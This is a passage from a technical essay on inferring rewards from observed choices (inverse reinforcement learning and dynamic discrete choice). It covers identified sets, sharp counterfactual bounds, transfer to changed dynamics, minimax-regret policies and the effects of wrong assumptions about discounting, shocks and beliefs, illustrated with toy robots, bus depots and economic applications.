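The sunlight reward has k = 0 and the switching reward has k = 1. After the fault, the log-odds of "switch" in room 1 are k − 1/3, so if k can be any number, the robot may choose "switch" with any probability between 0 and 1. But an engineer who only wants the best policy just needs to know whether k is above or below 1/3. If k is below 1/3, the robot should settle in room 2, by commanding "stay" in room 1 until it moves and "switch" from then on. If k is above 1/3, it should settle in room 1. At exactly 1/3, all policies are equally good.

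Suppose the true k is 0, and the engineer assumes only that the reward for "switch" in room 1 is no higher than the reward for "stay". Then k/2 can't be positive, so the engineer knows that settling in room 2 is best, even though k could still be any negative number. An analyst who wants to predict a softmax robot can conclude from the same assumption only that it will choose "switch" in room 1 at most 42 per cent of the time.

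### Sharp bounds

*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. The analyst states assumptions about the reward as linear equations and inequalities, chooses an intervention and names an outcome, such as a firm's average value. The method returns an interval for that outcome. The interval is sharp, meaning it contains exactly the values that follow from some reward that fits the observed choices and the assumptions.

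With S states, the choices leave S free numbers in the reward. Each independent equation removes one, while an inequality only restricts their range. The new choice probabilities can vary in at most as many directions as there are free numbers, and often in fewer. When only the dynamics change and the analyst assumes no equations, the number of directions is the rank of the stacked matrices A_a − A'_a. Diverting the bridge traffic therefore leaves a single curve of possible predictions, however many states the road map has. The prediction is unique if the rank is zero, which is the criterion we met earlier.

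To find the upper end of the interval, a computer searches over pairs of a reward r and new choice probabilities p' for the pair that makes the outcome largest. The pair must meet these conditions:

- r reproduces the observed choices under the training dynamics;
- r satisfies the assumed equations and inequalities;
- an agent with reward r chooses p' after the intervention.

Searching for the smallest outcome gives the lower end. All the conditions are linear in r, and only the last is nonlinear in p', so standard software can solve the problem even with many states. The analyst doesn't have to choose one reward and simulate its consequences. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (Li, 2026) takes the same approach to models that don't predict a single outcome, such as games with several equilibria. Li adds the conditions that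 define the new environment to those of the original model and treats the outcome as one more unknown parameter.

### What an entry subsidy does to a firm

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. An active firm earns 2 when demand is low and 4 when it is high, before a fixed cost of 0.5. Entry costs 5, the scrap value is 4.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The intervention cuts the entry cost by 20 per cent. The analyst knows the choice probabilities and the firm's earnings, but not its costs or scrap value.

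The weakest set of assumptions is that staying out of the market is worth zero and that the fixed and entry costs aren't negative. The next set adds that profit is higher when demand is high, and that entering costs at least one period's profit but no more than the average value of staying in the market for ever. The last set adds that the scrap value doesn't depend on demand.

| Assumptions | Change in share of time active (percentage points) | Change in the firm's average value |
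|---|---|---|
| True costs | −6.4 | 0.95 |
| Costs not negative | −12.4 to 0 | 0 to 1.82 |
| Also limits on profit | −12.4 to −3.4 | 0.45 to 1.82 |
| Also constant scrap value | −12.4 to −4.2 | 0.64 to 1.82 |

The firm spends less time in the market because re-entering is now cheaper. The weakest assumptions rule out an increase but not a zero effect, since the entry cost might be zero, and a 20 per cent cut would then change nothing. Adding the limits on profit rules out a zero effect, so the analyst knows that time in the market falls.

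We can work out the last row by hand, because only the scrap value s is still free. The choices imply an entry cost of s + 0.5 and a fixed cost of 0.95 − 0.1s. If the scrap value were 1 higher, the entry cost would have to be 1 higher, or the firm would enter more often than it does. The fixed cost would have to be 0.1 lower, because the firm loses a tenth of the scrap value by waiting another period for it. A fixed cost can't be negative, so s is at most 9.5. Entry must cost at least the profit from one period of high demand, so s is at least 2.83. The entry cost is then between 3.33 and 10, and the subsidy is worth between 0.67 and 2 per entry. The lowest and highest values of s give the ends of the intervals.

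The usual practice of setting the scrap value to zero conflicts with the assumption that entry costs at least one period's profit. By the same equations, the entry cost would be 0.5 and the fixed cost 0.95, so a new firm would earn 1.05 in its first period even when demand is low, more than twice its entry cost. An analyst who accepts the assumption, as many would, can therefore use the choices to rule out a scrap value of zero.

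### From exact probabilities to data

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the choice and transition probabilities, so errors in those estimates carry over to the ends of the interval. Kalouptsidi and colleagues construct a confidence set by testing each possible value of the outcome. For each value, they look for the reward that implies it, satisfies the assumptions and comes closest to explaining the estimated choices. If even that reward fits badly, they reject the value. The confidence set consists of the values they don't reject.

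To set the threshold for rejecting a fit, they repeat the calculation on many small random subsamples of the data, because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws samples as large as the original, can give the wrong threshold here. For N agents, they recommend subsamples of about N^(2/3) agents. They compute the interval while allowing the reward to miss the estimated choices by a small margin, then recompute it as they widen the margin step by step. The margin at which a value first enters the interval shows how well the best reward for that value fits, so they don't need a separate search for every possible value.

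They apply the method to export subsidies in Colombia, which Das, Roberts and Tybout studied in 2007. The data cover 64 producers of knitted fabric from 1981 to 1991, during which the share that exported rose from 12 to 18 per cent. Each firm decides every year whether to export. A government could pay exporters 2 per cent of their export revenue, 28 per cent of the fixed cost of exporting or 25 per cent of the cost of starting to export. The outcome is the long-run gain in export revenue per peso of subsidy. Das, Roberts and Tybout found that the revenue subsidy does best and the entry subsidy worst, but they set the scrap value to zero and assumed that the other costs never vary.

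The table shows the estimated gain under the same three sets of assumptions as before. The last column gives the 90 per cent confidence interval under the strongest set.

| Subsidy | Costs not negative | Also limits on profit | Also constant scrap value | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 13.5 to 18.0 |
| Fixed cost | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 11.0 to 13.7 |
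| Entry cost | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 | 5.0 to 13.6 |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate in every column because it adds a known amount to the reward. The limits on profit are enough to rank it above the other two subsidies, but those two can be ranked against each other only when the scrap value is constant. If firms with low export revenue can have high scrap values, an entry subsidy encourages them to enter and leave while firms with high revenue stay, so the subsidy brings in more revenue per peso. A constant scrap value rules this out and lowers the upper end of the interval from 12.9 to 9.4.

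Ranking the fixed-cost and entry subsidies in the middle column may still be possible even though their intervals overlap, because Kalouptsidi and colleagues compute each interval separately, while a single reward has to produce both gains. Suppose the robot starts in room 2 and k is between 0 and 0.3. Settling in room 2 is worth between 1.1 and 2, and settling in room 1 between 1.03 and 1.33. These intervals overlap, yet settling in room 2 is better by 2/3 − 2k, which is positive throughout the range. An analyst who wants a ranking should therefore bound the difference between the two outcomes, which the method allows.

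Sampling error is a bigger problem. With only 64 firms, the confidence interval for the entry subsidy is more than 15 times as wide as the estimated interval, and all three confidence intervals overlap slightly even under the strongest assumptions. The data therefore support the ranking less strongly than the estimated intervals suggest.

### Feasible sets in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call the identified set the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit a 2021 paper by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues with starting a line of work on how much data a learner needs to estimate this set. Better estimates don't make the set smaller. The 2021 paper assumed a finite number of states, an optimal expert and a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Later papers relaxed these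 assumptions.

Lazzati and Metelli observe that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the true reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead allows a margin for sampling error and then favours rewards with a simple structure, measured by sparsity and rank. It reports optimal or near-optimal behaviour when the learned rewards are used in a grid world with different dynamics. This is encouraging for agents whose goals are simple in that sense. Favouring simple rewards doesn't help with the robot, because the sunlight reward and the switching reward are equally sparse, each with two zeros among its four entries.

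A more cautious approach is to minimise the worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues call a feasible set good enough for a task only if all its members lead to the same result. Lazzati and Metelli replace this all-or-nothing test with a loss, which for transfer is the regret under the new dynamics. They choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set, and call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It can be infinite when the reward is unrestricted, as we saw earlier, but they assume that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

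Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more a person values one given policy than another, which is a narrower task than transfer. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so a computer can reliably find the largest and smallest differences over the feasible set by solving convex problems. The best single estimate is the midpoint between these two values, and its worst possible error is half the distance between them.

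In their demonstration, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the learner compares a policy that always steers right with one that always steers left. After six pieces of feedback, Alice's preference for steering right could be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The true figure is 0.39. Using the midpoint, 0.2, as the estimate limits the error to 0.82, while picking an arbitrary reward from the set could give an error of up to 1.64. Because the interval includes zero, the learner still cannot tell which policy Alice prefers.

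### Dynamics that change only a little

We saw that a reward learned in one environment can't transfer exactly to every law near the training law unless the reward is known up to a constant. Approximate transfer is possible if the engineer can limit the size of the reward. Let D be the largest distance between any two rewards that the engineer considers possible, where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Let e be how far the expert's behaviour is from the optimum under the learned reward in training, and let θ be the largest principal angle between the training and target shaping spaces. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the regret in the target is at most

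(2/η) · max{ 2e/σ, D² sin² θ },

where η and σ are positive constants that depend on the environment, the entropy bonus and the range of rewards.

Up to an error of √(2e/σ), the learned and true rewards differ by a shaping term of the training law. Only the part of this term that isn't shaping in the target can cause regret there, and that part has length at most D sin θ. The relevant distance between the two rewards is therefore at most √(2e/σ) + D sin θ. The regret is at most the square of this distance divided by 2η, which gives the bound.

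More demonstrations reduce e but leave D and θ unchanged, so beyond some point they no longer improve the guarantee. The angle θ shrinks at least in proportion to the change in the transition probabilities. Once e is negligible, halving a small change therefore cuts the bound on regret to about a quarter. The constant of proportionality contains γ/(1 − γ), so for the same guarantee, a patient agent, with γ near 1, needs the new dynamics to be much closer to the original.

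We can compute the actual loss for the robot when the true reward is sunlight, the engineer has learned the switching reward, and the regret includes the entropy bonus.

| New dynamics | Largest angle | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| "Switch" works 51 per cent of the time | 0.23° | 0.00001 |
| "Switch" works 60 per cent of the time | 2.1° | 0.001 |
| Wiring fault | 37° | 0.24 |

The loss grows almost exactly in proportion to sin² θ, but it also grows with the error in the reward. If the engineer had learned the reward with k = 100 instead, even the change from 50 to 51 per cent would cause a loss of about 0.11. No neighbourhood of the training law is safe without some limit on k.

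### Choosing a policy when the answer is still open

Suppose the wiring fault has occurred and the engineer knows only that k is between 0 and 1. Each place to settle is best for some values of k in this range. The next table gives the regret of four policies, measured in reward without the entropy bonus. The figures are the same from either starting room, and every policy's regret is largest at either k = 0 or k = 1.

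| Policy | Regret if k = 0 | Regret if k = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in room 2 | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Settle in room 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Toss a fair coin at the start | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Choose room 1 with probability 2/3 at the start | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

Lazzati and Metelli's rule, minimax regret, selects the last policy because no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. Each policy's value is linear in k, and all policies have the same value at k = 1/3. So two thirds of a policy's regret at k = 0 plus one third of its regret at k = 1 always equals 4/9, which means the larger of the two regrets is at least 4/9.

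To get this result, the engineer has to install the policy itself rather than a reward for the robot to maximise. A reward-maximising robot could settle in either room only if both commands were equally good everywhere, and then maximising the reward wouldn't favour choosing room 1 with probability 2/3 over any other probability. Lazzati and Metelli similarly point out that when a learner must report a reward, the one with the smallest worst-case loss may lie outside the feasible set, although researchers have concentrated on finding one inside it.

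The right probabilities depend on how much regret each action could cause. In another example by Lazzati and Metelli, a learner chooses once between two actions. One candidate reward gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, while the other gives 1 − Δ and 1. Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing each action half the time. But if Δ is 0.1, this risks a regret of 0.5, whereas always taking the first action risks only 0.1. To minimise the worst-case regret, the learner should take the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ), or 10 times in 11, which risks about 0.09.

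Maximin value, a different cautious rule, picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, regardless of what other policies would have earned. If the robot starts in room 1, settling in room 2 is worth 2/3 − k and settling in room 1 is worth k. A fair coin toss between them is worth 1/3 whatever k is, and no policy guarantees more. If the robot starts in room 2, the rule picks settling in room 1, which guarantees 1/3.

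Maximin value suits an engineer who has to guarantee a minimum level of performance and can measure that level, for instance in money. Its weakness in inverse reinforcement learning is that it depends on the overall level of each candidate reward, which cannot be inferred from choices. Suppose we add k to every entry of the reward table. For each k this adds a constant, so it changes no behaviour and no regret. But from room 1, settling in room 2 is now worth 2/3 + k and settling in room 1 is worth 3k. The maximin choice therefore changes from the coin toss to always settling in room 2, the policy with the largest worst-case regret in the table.

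Minimax regret avoids this problem because the constant cancels when we compare two policies under the same reward. But it depends on the most extreme reward the engineer will consider. If k could be as high as 10, the minimax-regret policy would settle in room 1 with probability 29/30, even if the engineer thought values above 1 were very unlikely. Its worst-case regret would still be below 2/3, because the regret from settling in room 1 is never more than 2/3 when k is at least 0. Assuming the sign of k is therefore enough to keep the regret finite, but the policy depends largely on the upper limit.

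The rule can also reverse its choice between two policies when a third becomes available. Suppose the robot starts in room 1 and can't randomise, so minimax regret selects settling in room 1. Now add a sun deck worth 5/3 if k = 0 and −5 if k = 1, with its value varying linearly in between. The deck's value at k = 0 raises the worst regret of settling in room 1 to 5/3. The worst regret of settling in room 2 stays at 4/3, and that of settling on the deck is 6. The rule therefore switches to room 2, even though the robot won't use the deck.

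Randomising also has a practical drawback, because 4/9 is an average over the draw. That average makes sense for a large fleet of robots, a third of which settle in room 2, but the owner of a single robot that drew room 2 still loses 4/3 if k turns out to be 1.

An engineer who can assign probabilities to the values of k doesn't need a worst-case rule. Lazzati and Metelli mention Bayesian methods that minimise the average loss instead. For the robot, only the average of k matters. The robot should settle in room 2 if the average is below 1/3 and in room 1 if it is above 1/3. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average is 1/2 and the robot goes to room 1, which is the wrong choice when the true reward is sunlight. More demonstrations in the old environment wouldn't correct the engineer's probabilities, because every value of k leads to the same choices there.

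## What if the assumptions about the agent are wrong?

To infer rewards from choices, an analyst must assume a discount factor, a distribution for the shocks and the agent's beliefs about where each action leads. The analyst also assumes that the agent chooses well given all of these and, for transfer, that its reward stays the same when the dynamics change. If the reward is unrestricted, mistakes about the discount factor, the shocks or the beliefs don't worsen the fit, because some reward reproduces the choices observed under the old dynamics whatever the analyst assumes about these.

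The mistakes show up in the reward instead. Suppose the agent believes that action a moves it according to the matrix B_a, while the analyst uses the actual matrix P_a, and a discount factor γ̂ in place of the true γ. The true reward is log p_a + V − γB_aV. The analyst's estimate, apart from shaping, is log p_a + V − γ̂P_aV, so it contains the error

(γB_a − γ̂P_a)V.

The agent chose some actions because of the states they lead to, and the analyst has counted part of that motive as immediate reward. The learned reward stays the same when the dynamics change, even though the agent's motive for those actions changes.

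### The discount factor

In the bus depot example, the manager replaces 10 per cent of new engines and 50 per cent of old ones. If any replacement costs R and new engines cost nothing to run, these choices imply a running cost of 2.20 for old engines whatever γ is. They also imply that a new engine is worth log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61 more than an old one. The replacement cost has to offset the discounted value of this advantage, so it does depend on γ: R = 2.20 + 1.61γ. The table shows what analysts who assume different discount factors would predict for the gentler routes, where a new engine that the manager keeps stays new half of the time.

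| Assumed γ | Estimated R | Predicted replacements, new and old engines (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 10 and 50 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 8 and 55 |
| 0.9 | 3.65 | 7 and 64 |
| 0.99 | 3.79 | 7 and 67 |

All four models fit the old choices exactly.

A wrong discount factor also makes predictions wrong when they can be made without knowing the reward. If the depot charges the manager 1 for each replacement and γ is 0.9, every reward in the identified set implies that the manager will replace 32 per cent of old engines. With γ = 0 the figure is 27 per cent, because a manager who ignores the future doesn't consider later charges. The test for harmless changes in dynamics, A_a = A'_a, also depends on γ. The robot with slipping wheels and a stronger motor passed because its ratio stayed at 2. If its discount factor is actually 0.9, the same change in dynamics lowers the ratio from 10 to about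 3.5, and the robot fails.

Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices alone can't separate the discount factor γ from the reward. For example, the reward log π(a|s) fits the choices for any γ because it gives the agent no reason to look ahead. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) reports that most applied studies fix γ between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values.

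Magnac and Thesmar identify γ by restricting the difference in expected discounted utility between two sequences of choices. Abbring and Daljord (2020) put the restriction on the reward itself, where an analyst can judge it more easily. They assume that the reward is the same at two different state-action pairs. If the agent still behaves differently at the two, the difference must come from the future rewards it expects.

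Suppose engines pass through three ages, new, middle-aged and old, and a warranty makes the first two equally cheap to run. Replacement still costs the same at every age. The manager replaces 10 per cent of new engines, 17 per cent of middle-aged ones and 34 per cent of old ones. This month's costs can't explain why the manager replaces more middle-aged engines than new ones. The middle-aged engine is just closer to becoming expensive. Writing L for the log-odds of replacement and p for its probability, equal running costs require

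γ = (L_middle − L_new) / log(p_old / p_middle) ≈ 0.61/0.69 ≈ 0.88.

The equation has one solution here. In general, it is a power series in γ and may have many solutions. According to Hao and colleagues, later work by Abbring and others showed that there are at most as many solutions as states.

Hao and colleagues use restrictions on the shape of the reward, such as that it rises with some variable or does so more and more slowly. The agent's choices leave S numbers about the reward undetermined, and γ is also unknown, so the analyst needs at least S + 1 equations to determine both the reward and γ. Under a rank condition, each equation beyond the first S gives a polynomial equation in γ. Inequalities give a range of possible values for γ. For example, if the analyst of the depot knows only that a middle-aged engine costs no less to run than a new one, γ can be at most 0.88.

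The method has been applied to the crop choices of farmers in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. Farmers there differ in how strictly they rotate crops, so the model allows for several hidden types of field. For the type on which corn follows corn about 40 per cent of the time, assuming that the payoff rises with market profitability puts γ between 0.681 and 0.848. The whole interval is below the values that most studies assume. This result depends on how well the model separates the types, and on the assumption that the distribution of the shocks is known.

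### The shocks

A mistake about the overall scale of the shocks is often harmless. If an analyst assumes a scale of 1 when it is really 2, the estimated reward is half the true one, but predictions under new dynamics are still correct if the scale stays the same. The mistake matters if the analyst adds a penalty in fixed units to the reward, or if an engineer gives the reward to a robot that randomises less than the demonstrator did.

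The shape of the shock distribution is a harder problem. The driver crosses the bridge on 29 per cent of mornings, and under Gumbel shocks a toll of 0.5 lowers this to 20 per cent. But the response depends on how often the driver prefers the bridge by less than 0.5, which can't be inferred from the 29 per cent alone. If any shape is allowed, the new share can be almost anything between 0 and 29 per cent. A change of dynamics that leaves the shaping space unchanged avoids this problem, since behaviour then stays the same under any shock distribution.

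With more states, the data constrain the distribution more tightly. Norets and Tang consider agents with two actions. In each state, the agent takes one action if its advantage in value over the other exceeds a random threshold, so each choice probability gives one point on the distribution of thresholds. The average threshold between two neighbouring points must also lie between them. Norets and Tang prove that an unknown distribution must satisfy only conditions of this kind. The conditions are linear, so a computer can quickly check whether some distribution and some permitted reward fit both the old choice probabilities and a proposed set of new ones.

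Norets and Tang tried this on simulated data from Rust's bus engine model, with 90 mileage brackets. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the two parameters of the cost function could be five times as large as the values that generated the data. When running costs didn't have to be linear in mileage, some rewards in the identified set were off by more than a factor of a thousand. Norets and Tang then raised the monthly probability that a bus stays in its bracket from 39 to 60 per cent. The range of possible replacement rates under these new dynamics was narrow in most brackets but much wider from the 85th upwards.

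A likely reason is that the new replacement rates are higher than the old ones. At the highest mileages they exceed any rate in the data, so predicting them means extrapolating beyond the known points of the distribution. The narrow ranges elsewhere also depend on assuming linear running costs and a constant replacement cost. Norets and Tang assume that the shocks have the same distribution in every state, because their method would otherwise yield little information.

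Buchholz, Shum and Xu, in *Semiparametric estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, also leave the distribution unspecified, but give conditions under which the data still identify the parameters of the reward. An analyst who thinks the Gumbel distribution is only approximately right can use an approach between these and the usual one. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, consider all distributions within a chosen distance of the assumed one and find the smallest and largest predictions among them. The analyst has to re-estimate the reward for each distribution before predicting, because the distribution affects both the estimate and the prediction. This is feasible to compute because, for a given reward, the search over distributions reduces to a convex problem with few variables. As the distance grows, the range of predictions approaches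 the one for a completely unknown distribution.

To apply the method to the toll, we measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assumed distribution of thresholds, and we allow any distribution with a divergence of at most 0.01. The driver will then cross on between 16 and 23 per cent of mornings. A divergence of 0.01 is small. The analyst never sees the thresholds, and even someone who could see them directly would need about 300 to favour the right distribution by odds of 20 to 1.

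A wrong assumption about the shocks and a wrong discount factor can also offset each other, so that the model still fits the data. Norets and Tang found that every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the bus engine data if the distribution of the shocks is unrestricted. When they kept that distribution close to the usual one, they could rule out discount factors below 0.52.

### What the agent believes

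Analysts usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It lets the analyst estimate the agent's beliefs by counting transitions, without asking the agent about them.

Suppose a human operator steers the robot between its two rooms and wants it in the sun. The operator mistakenly believes that "switch" always works, when it works half the time. In room 1, the operator then commands "switch" 62 per cent of the time instead of 58. An engineer who assumes a state-only reward and correct beliefs will conclude that a step in the sun is worth 1.5 instead of 1, which is a fairly mild error. But if the operator thinks that "stay" moves the robot half the time and "switch" keeps it still, the engineer will infer a reward of −1 for the sunny room and build a robot that avoids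 the sun. The one test of the state-only model detects neither error.

Wrong beliefs also mean that predicting agents' behavior requires different information from advising them. To predict what drivers will do after a diversion, a traffic planner needs to know what they will believe about the new road map. Drivers who haven't heard about the diversion will keep crossing the bridge at the old rate, as a copied policy would predict. To advise drivers, a navigation app should combine their true reward with the actual map.

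An agent's choices aren't enough to identify both its rewards and its beliefs. With ten states and four actions, there are only 30 independent choice probabilities, but 40 rewards and 360 free transition probabilities in the agent's beliefs. Even someone who knew the rewards exactly would have to restrict the beliefs to infer them. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and others that does this. The researchers set the server's reward to 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and assume a simple form for the server's beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. They can then infer those beliefs from where the players serve. This method can't be used to learn an agent's goal, because it requires knowing the goal in advance, as we do in tennis.

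### People who don't choose as the model supposes

Most methods assume some form of noisy optimality. Skalse and Abate argue that the relation between preferences and behaviour is far too complex for such a model to be exactly right, and that the important question is whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward. They derive exactly how an agent may depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong.

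Small departures from the softmax model can greatly change the inferred reward when an action is rare. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action once in 10,000 opportunities. Under the model, this implies that the action is worth 9.2 less than the safe one. If the agent also slips 1 per cent of the time and picks one of the two actions at random, each choice probability changes by at most half a percentage point, but the inferred difference drops to 5.3. If an engineer then uses this reward in a setting where the dangerous action brings a larger benefit, the robot may take it.

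The analyst can also be wrong about discounting. There is much psychological evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which means that a delay matters more when it is close. Suppose someone weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). This person takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 now, but prefers 15 in eleven days to 10 in ten days. An analyst who assumes a constant γ infers from the first choice that γ is below 2/3 and from the second that it is above 2/3. If the data contain only choices of the first kind, the analyst will conclude that the person is impatient and see no sign that the assumption is wrong.

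The analyst can also be wrong about which actions were available. Suppose a driver is indifferent between the roads, but the bridge is closed every other morning, so the driver crosses on 25 per cent of mornings. An analyst who doesn't know about the closures will infer that the driver dislikes the bridge route by 1.1, and will predict half the actual traffic on a bridge that never closes. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 paper by Freedman and others which found that mistakes about the available choices can sometimes be catastrophic.

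One remedy is to build better models of behaviour. Researchers have developed versions of IRL for hyperbolic discounters and risk-sensitive people, and Skalse and Abate report experimental evidence from 2021 that errors in the reward shrink as the behavioural model improves. Another idea is to learn the behavioural model from data along with the reward, but a person who competently pursues a goal acts exactly like one who competently avoids the opposite goal. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that learning both at once always allows such degenerate solutions, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. The learner therefore needs information beyond the behaviour itself about how good the person is at getting what they want.

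### Does the reward stay the same?

Economists often credit Robert Lucas (1976) with the case for estimating preferences instead of copying behaviour. His argument applies only if preferences stay the same when policy changes. If the reward also changes by some function h(s,a) when the dynamics change, the analyst's prediction is right only if h happens to be a shaping term under the new dynamics.

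For the depot, the estimated reward implies that gentler routes will raise the replacement rate for old engines from 50 to 64 per cent. But gentler routes may also reduce wear, and so the cost of running an old engine. If that cost falls from 2.20 to 1.20 a month, the manager will replace only 28 per cent of old engines. The analyst would then have predicted a rise when the rate fell, even though the model of the manager was right in every respect before the change. The analyst could not have learned this from records of the old routes, and so needs some knowledge of engines as well.

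An experiment can test whether a prediction survives a change of policy. Rawat and Rust cite a well-known example from Mexico, where a government programme paid parents for sending their children to school. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) estimated a dynamic model of how parents decide about schooling and having children, leaving out data from families already receiving the subsidy. They then used the model to predict the programme's effects. The predictions tracked the effects measured in a randomised experiment.

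This supports several assumptions at once. The parents seem to have looked ahead roughly as modelled, and to have valued the payment much as they valued other income. The programme also doesn't seem to have changed their attitude to school enough to make the predictions inaccurate.

The subsidy test is much weaker evidence about transfer to new dynamics. The subsidy added a payment to one of the parents' options and left the consequences of a year at school largely unchanged. Once the analyst knows how much parents value money, the payment is a known addition to the reward, so a model with an arbitrary normalisation would have predicted the results just as well as one with the true reward. To distinguish the two models, researchers would need an experiment that changes where actions lead, for example one in which better teaching makes pupils more likely to pass each grade.

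### Sampling error

Even when every assumption is right, the analyst must estimate the choice and transition probabilities from a limited number of observations. With few states, the analyst can use standard statistical formulas to calculate how the estimation errors affect the prediction. With many states, analysts use neural networks or other flexible methods, which reduce noise by smoothing over similar states. This smoothing introduces a bias that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for.

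Flexible IRL methods typically come without valid confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, shows how to construct them for quantities that depend on the reward. These include the value of a given policy, the value of a softmax policy in a changed setting, and summaries of the reward itself once the analyst has normalised it. The paper treats each quantity as a smooth function of the choice and transition probabilities, so an analyst can work out how a small error in the probabilities affects the answer and correct for it. The correction leaves only effects of roughly the square of the original error, so an error of 5 per cent matters about as much as one of a quarter of a per cent would have before.

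The intervals are computed assuming that the softmax model and any normalisation are correct, so a false normalisation puts the interval for the reward around the wrong value.

Flexible methods also learn little about states that the agent seldom visits. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, propose a way to estimate rewards without first estimating the transition probabilities, and prove that it converges to the right answer if the reward of one action is known in each state. They measure accuracy by the average squared error over the states and actions in the expert's data. Under new dynamics, the agent may often visit states that contributed almost nothing to this average, and the estimated reward there can be badly wrong even if the average is small.

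In the depot example, assuming the wrong discount factor causes a larger error than sampling does. With records of 1,000 months that began with a new engine and 1,000 that began with an old one, the 95 per cent interval for the replacement rate of old engines on gentler routes is 64 per cent, plus or minus about 3 points. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.5 instead of the true 0.9 gets an equally narrow interval around 55 per cent, which excludes the right answer. More records would narrow that interval but would not correct the error.
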